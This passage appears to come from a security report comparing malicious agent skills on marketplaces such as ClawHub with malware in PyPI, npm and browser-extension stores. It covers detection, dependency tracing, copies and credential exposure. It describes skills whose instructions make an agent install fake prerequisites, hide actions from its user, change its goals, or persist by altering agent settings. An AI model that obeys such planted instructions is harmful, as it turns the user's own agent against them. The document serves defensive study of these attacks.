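| Whether removal reaches existing copies | *Cutting the Gordian Knot*: malicious packages remain on mirrors | — | — | Jia and colleagues: copies remained in another repository |

The dashes mark points that these studies don't compare. Those points matter to an attacker who earns money for as long as a skill stays installed. A store that could disable installed copies remotely would end that income, but removing the skill's listing doesn't, as the cloned Paperclip skills showed.

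### Familiar malware in a new container

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker needs to know less to write a malicious skill than to attack through a browser extension. An extension attack takes JavaScript and knowledge of the browser's programming interface, whereas they compare writing a malicious skill to writing a phishing email. Of the 632 harmful features they labelled in their 157 malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in bundled scripts.

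Those percentages measure where the harmful material is, not what kind of attack it is. Only 209 of the 632 features belonged to attacks aimed at the agent's instructions, such as telling the agent to hide an action from its user. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md, at least 323 of the 532 features in that file were of other kinds, such as commands to download and run outside code. An attacker who writes such a command still needs a program for it to download. The phishing comparison therefore suits an email skill that secretly copies messages to the attacker better than a skill that installs a password stealer.

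A malicious Android app may have to exploit a flaw to gain more privileges, but a skill starts with the user's privileges. In Liu and colleagues' study, the median malicious skill covered three of six attack stages, a list that includes collecting credentials, running code and sending data out. They write that Android malware took years to reach comparable coverage and that skills did so within three months. They didn't measure Android malware on the same scale, so the difference in speed is uncertain. Attackers who turned to skills could also reuse methods already developed elsewhere.

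Guo and colleagues found evidence of such reuse in a malicious skill called math-calculator, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine. Its code works identically to code in an older PyPI package, except that it connects to a different address. Of the 703 malicious skills the team collected from ClawHub, 607 contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Only 12 (1.7%) targeted the agent itself, for instance by changing its goals or which instructions it obeys.

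Both findings can be true of the same skill. Its written instructions persuade the user or agent to install ordinary malware. The instructions replace the software flaw an attacker might otherwise need, and the malware does what it would do in a package. This saves the attacker work and money, since the instructions are easy to write and the malware can be copied or rented.

The 12 skills that target the agent are the strongest evidence that malicious skills differ in kind from package malware. One of them, project-init, changes the agent's settings so that every later session fetches and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never invokes the skill again. Deleting the skill's folder would not undo that change. Guo and colleagues found no equivalent in package malware for attacks on an agent's goals, identity or session.

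The 1.7% figure may understate how common such attacks are. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills, and if none of the 12 came from those accounts, the 12 would make up 9% of the remaining skills. The team also started its search from public reports, which may miss attacks that involve no recognisable malware. About 10% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues identified were Agent Hijackers, although the two studies define their categories differently.

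A marketplace can't simply reuse the scanners that package registries have developed. Guo and colleagues ran five of them on MalSkillBench. GuardDog, from the software company Datadog, detected 15.4% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 49 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Microsoft's OSSGadget detected 97.3% but wrongly flagged 3,587. The package scanners, like VirusTotal, might do better against another campaign of ordinary malware.

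### Cleaning up dependencies

After a marketplace removes a malicious skill, it needs to know which other skills depend on it. Jia and colleagues looked for such dependencies in 1,434,046 skills listed on skillsmp.com in June 2026. They wrote a program that reads a skill's header, instructions and code to find the other skills, packages and outside services it needs. In a test on 500 documents that two researchers had labelled by hand, the program found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct.

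Of the skills, 36.60% depended on something else, but only 1.40% had a header field that could declare the dependency. By contrast, package registries have standard formats for listing dependencies, and npm has an audit command that checks a project for known problems. A skill marketplace has to work out the dependencies from the skills' text before it can warn the affected authors.

Known malicious skills were rare in the collection. Jia and colleagues matched 194 skills, about 0.01% of the collection, to publicly reported names. Of these, 26 (13.40%) were affected only through a dependency, so checking each skill separately would have missed them. The 13.40% is a share of the 194 matched skills, although the paper presents it as a share of skills.

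About four months after ClawHavoc became public, the team also found copies of two skills from the clawhub family in someone else's GitHub repository. ClawHub could remove its own listings, but not these copies. Any skill in that repository that used the collection could still load them. The study doesn't report whether anyone installed the copies, so it doesn't show that the attacker kept earning.

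Blocking malicious skills by name would be a poor substitute for tracing copies. In the collection, 58.73% of skills shared a name with at least one other, and nearly all of these shared names referred to files with different contents. Blocking a name could therefore remove harmless skills and still miss a renamed copy of the malicious one.

Skills can also inherit problems from package registries. The skill windows-95-web-designer declares no packages and only three other skills as dependencies, but those three bring in 1,754 packages. axios, a popular npm package that attackers compromised in 2026, was a dependency of 3,413 skills. In 98% of them, it came in through another dependency, so their developers may not have known that the attack concerned them.

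Not all 3,413 were necessarily at risk. Jia and colleagues attribute the exposure to install instructions that don't name a version. Users who followed those instructions while the malicious release was current could have received it, but those who installed the skill after npm removed it would get a clean release. Pandey and colleagues found at least one dependency without a fixed version in 2,830 of the 2,871 listings that declared any, so most of these listings leave users open to later malicious updates.

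Skill dependencies are also slightly more concentrated than those on npm. On a scale from 0 (authors rely equally on every component) to 1 (they all rely on the same one), skills score 0.925 and npm 0.87. Protecting a few widely used skills would therefore help many others. Attackers can target those skills for the same reason, as in Nagaraj and Lee's model of shared components.

### Finding modified copies

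Many skills are edited versions of other skills, with no dependency linking them. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the SKILL.md files of 137,470 skills. Its program measures the similarity of the header, the prose and the code separately, then estimates the probability that two files are versions of the same skill. At the strict setting used for the main results, about 98% of its matches on a labelled test set were correct.

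Two thirds of the skills (66.8%) had at least one match, but only 14.6% were exact duplicates. A marketplace that searched only for exact copies of a malicious skill would therefore miss most related files. Some matches may have arisen independently, since similarity alone doesn't prove copying.

To see how far a security problem might extend, Zhu and colleagues selected 938 skills containing risky code patterns, such as commands for taking remote control of a machine. They traced matches from these to 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors, and 96% of the links were between skills by different authors. Suspending one author's account would leave most of these related skills online.

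The 938 starting skills are not confirmed malware. Many contain the kind of test attacks that security professionals use, and some of those are legitimate tools. Only 2,676 of the 16,587 links (16%) led to a skill with the same risky pattern. At the earlier price of $15 per review, checking all 6,376 related skills would cost about $95,600. Searching for the pattern first would leave at most 2,676 skills to review, at a cost of no more than about $40,100.

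Real malware is a stronger reason not to remove every similar skill. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills in the collection that installed ClawHavoc's Atomic Stealer. The closest matches to these skills usually contained the same useful instructions without the malware, and only three links led to another skill with the malware. The attackers had apparently added malware to skills that other people were also sharing. Removing everything that looked similar would mostly have punished harmless publishers, possibly including the original author.

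Similarity is therefore best used to choose which skills to inspect. An inspector can then look for the malicious command or the attacker's server address, both of which an attacker may reuse under a new name and description. This works less well when the attacker also changes the server, as one did in May when returning to ClawHub with ClawHavoc's method.

### Deciding which credentials to replace

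A user who discovers a malicious skill also has to work out what it could access. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from ClawHub and skillsmp.com in July and August 2026 and inferred each skill's abilities from its files. Half appeared able to run system commands, about 31% to send data over the network, and 13% to use credentials. The 13% figure probably understates how many could obtain credentials, because a skill that can run commands can often read password files too.

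Users can learn little of this from what authors declare. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 named at least one tool in the allowed-tools field, and 457 of those left out something the skill could do. The field has no term for reading credentials. In at least one major agent, listing a tool only removes its confirmation prompts and doesn't prevent the skill from using unlisted tools.

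Earlier studies of Android apps and browser extensions found that developers usually requested more access than they needed. Skills show the opposite pattern, under-declaration, which Pandey and colleagues attribute to a difference in enforcement. An app doesn't work if its developer forgets to request a permission, so developers have a reason to ask for too much, but a skill works even if its declaration is incomplete. Authors on ClawHub named tools more often than those on skillsmp.com (17.7% of listings compared with 9.9%), but 88% of their declarations left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp.com. Encouraging more authors to declare tools would not by itself make the declarations reliable.

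After a malicious skill has run, it is safest to replace every credential the agent's session could reach. In the first worked example there were six, and the owner would have to replace them all even if the listing mentioned none. A record of one session wouldn't be enough to rule any of them out either. When Pandey and colleagues ran the skills in a sandbox, only 518 invoked the command line, although about half the listings showed signs that the skill could.

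A marketplace could use the same information before publication. The study found 397 listings that could both use credentials and send data out. Reviewing them by hand at $15 each would cost about $6,000. Most are presumably legitimate, since connecting to a paid service requires both abilities, but a later malicious update to one of them could do unusual damage.

These figures come from a scanner built by Metano Labs, which employs most of the paper's authors, and nobody outside the company has checked the scanner's labels. The sample also leaves out the most popular and the least used skills. The shares are therefore more useful as a rough picture of what skills can do than as exact rates for either marketplace.

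### How older registries have fared

Attackers still use PyPI despite its years of experience with them. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) checked 91,949 packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, about 0.1% of the total. *MalGuard* (2025) examined 64,348 packages uploaded between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025, and manual review confirmed 113 as malicious, or 0.18%. *MalGuard*'s rate is close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed among skills, and both are far below the 0.95% on ClawHub in April 2026. However, the PyPI studies counted only recent uploads, and each study missed whatever its detector couldn't find.

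PyPI does respond to reports. Its maintainers removed all 219 packages reported in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*. Those packages had received 39,420 downloads in three months, an average of 180 each. The maintainers also removed at least 109 of the 113 packages that *MalGuard* found.

But some malicious packages last for years. *CHASE* (2026) describes one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It received 37,100 downloads, about 28 a day. If every download were an install, they would be worth about $37,000 to the attacker at the earlier average of $1 per install.

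One long-lived package can dominate the average lifetime. If 99 packages lasted one day each and another lasted 1,340 days, the average would be about 14 days, although nearly all attackers had only one day. As in the money example, a registry that removes most malware quickly may therefore still be worth attacking.

In March 2024, attackers uploaded so many packages with names resembling popular ones that PyPI temporarily stopped accepting new packages, according to *CHASE*. The suspension blocked further attacks of that kind, but it also kept legitimate authors from publishing new packages. A skill marketplace that can't keep up with submissions may also have to choose between letting in malicious skills and suspending all new submissions.

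npm has a more targeted way to prevent a repeat attack. After removing a malicious package, it can put a harmless placeholder under the same name, which keeps anyone else from claiming it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studied package names that language models recommend to programmers and found 13 that npm had replaced in this way. Without the placeholders, an attacker could have claimed a name that models were already recommending. Placeholders don't stop someone from choosing a slightly different name, as the publisher of clawhub did with clawdhub1.

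Copies of a package can also remain elsewhere after the main registry removes it. Many organisations download packages from mirrors, which are servers that copy a registry's contents. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found over 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI's major mirrors. A mirror that doesn't copy deletions can keep supplying a package after PyPI removes it. Skill copies are harder to trace because their authors often edit them, whereas a mirror normally keeps the package's name and version.

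Account theft defeats many of the checks on new publishers. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 incidents, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The incidents run from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios in 2026. The attacker inherits the package's users and its good record, and if the registry suspends the account, the rightful owner bears the loss. Requiring a deposit from publishers would have the same flaw, since the money at risk would be the owner's.

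Stolen credentials also let npm attacks spread themselves. The Shai-Hulud worms of 2025 searched infected machines for publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of more packages. The worms affected many packages, but *A Difference Without a Distinction* includes only one or two packages from each campaign of that size.

Faster removal can stop such a worm from spreading, as well as reduce the attacker's income. Suppose each infected release reaches 1,000 machines, and one machine in 500 holds the credentials to publish another package. Each release then leads to two more, for a reproduction number of 2. If the registry removed each release after it reached 250 machines, the reproduction number would fall to 0.5, and the worm would die out.

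Skills could support the same cycle, because many of their users are developers with their own publishing credentials. The TrojanPony attackers carried out one step of the cycle themselves when they published through a developer's stolen access token, but that doesn't show that a skill worm has spread by itself. The simulated spread between agents in *AgentWorm* didn't require publishing credentials.

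Browser extension stores have stronger controls than either kind of registry. *Agent Skills in the Wild* lists sandboxing, code signing and, on the Chrome Web Store, mandatory review. Chrome's current rules, Manifest V3, also restrict code that an extension fetches from elsewhere. Even so, Liu and colleagues cite research that found thousands of extensions secretly sending out user data. An extension that needs to read web pages to do its job can misuse that permission without breaking out of the sandbox.

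A rule against fetching outside code would interfere with the fake prerequisites in most of the skills that Guo and colleagues collected, at least when the agent does the installing. It wouldn't stop users from installing the malware themselves, as ClawHavoc's instructions often had them do. It would also cause problems for honest authors, since 2,871 of the 6,309 listings that Pandey and colleagues examined declare a dependency. A marketplace could instead allow only fixed versions of approved packages, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

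Li and colleagues propose a narrower change that would help after an account theft. The agent's software would record a fingerprint of the skill's contents at installation and ask for approval again if they changed, so a thief could not alter an installed skill without the user's knowledge. The protection would depend on users checking what had changed.
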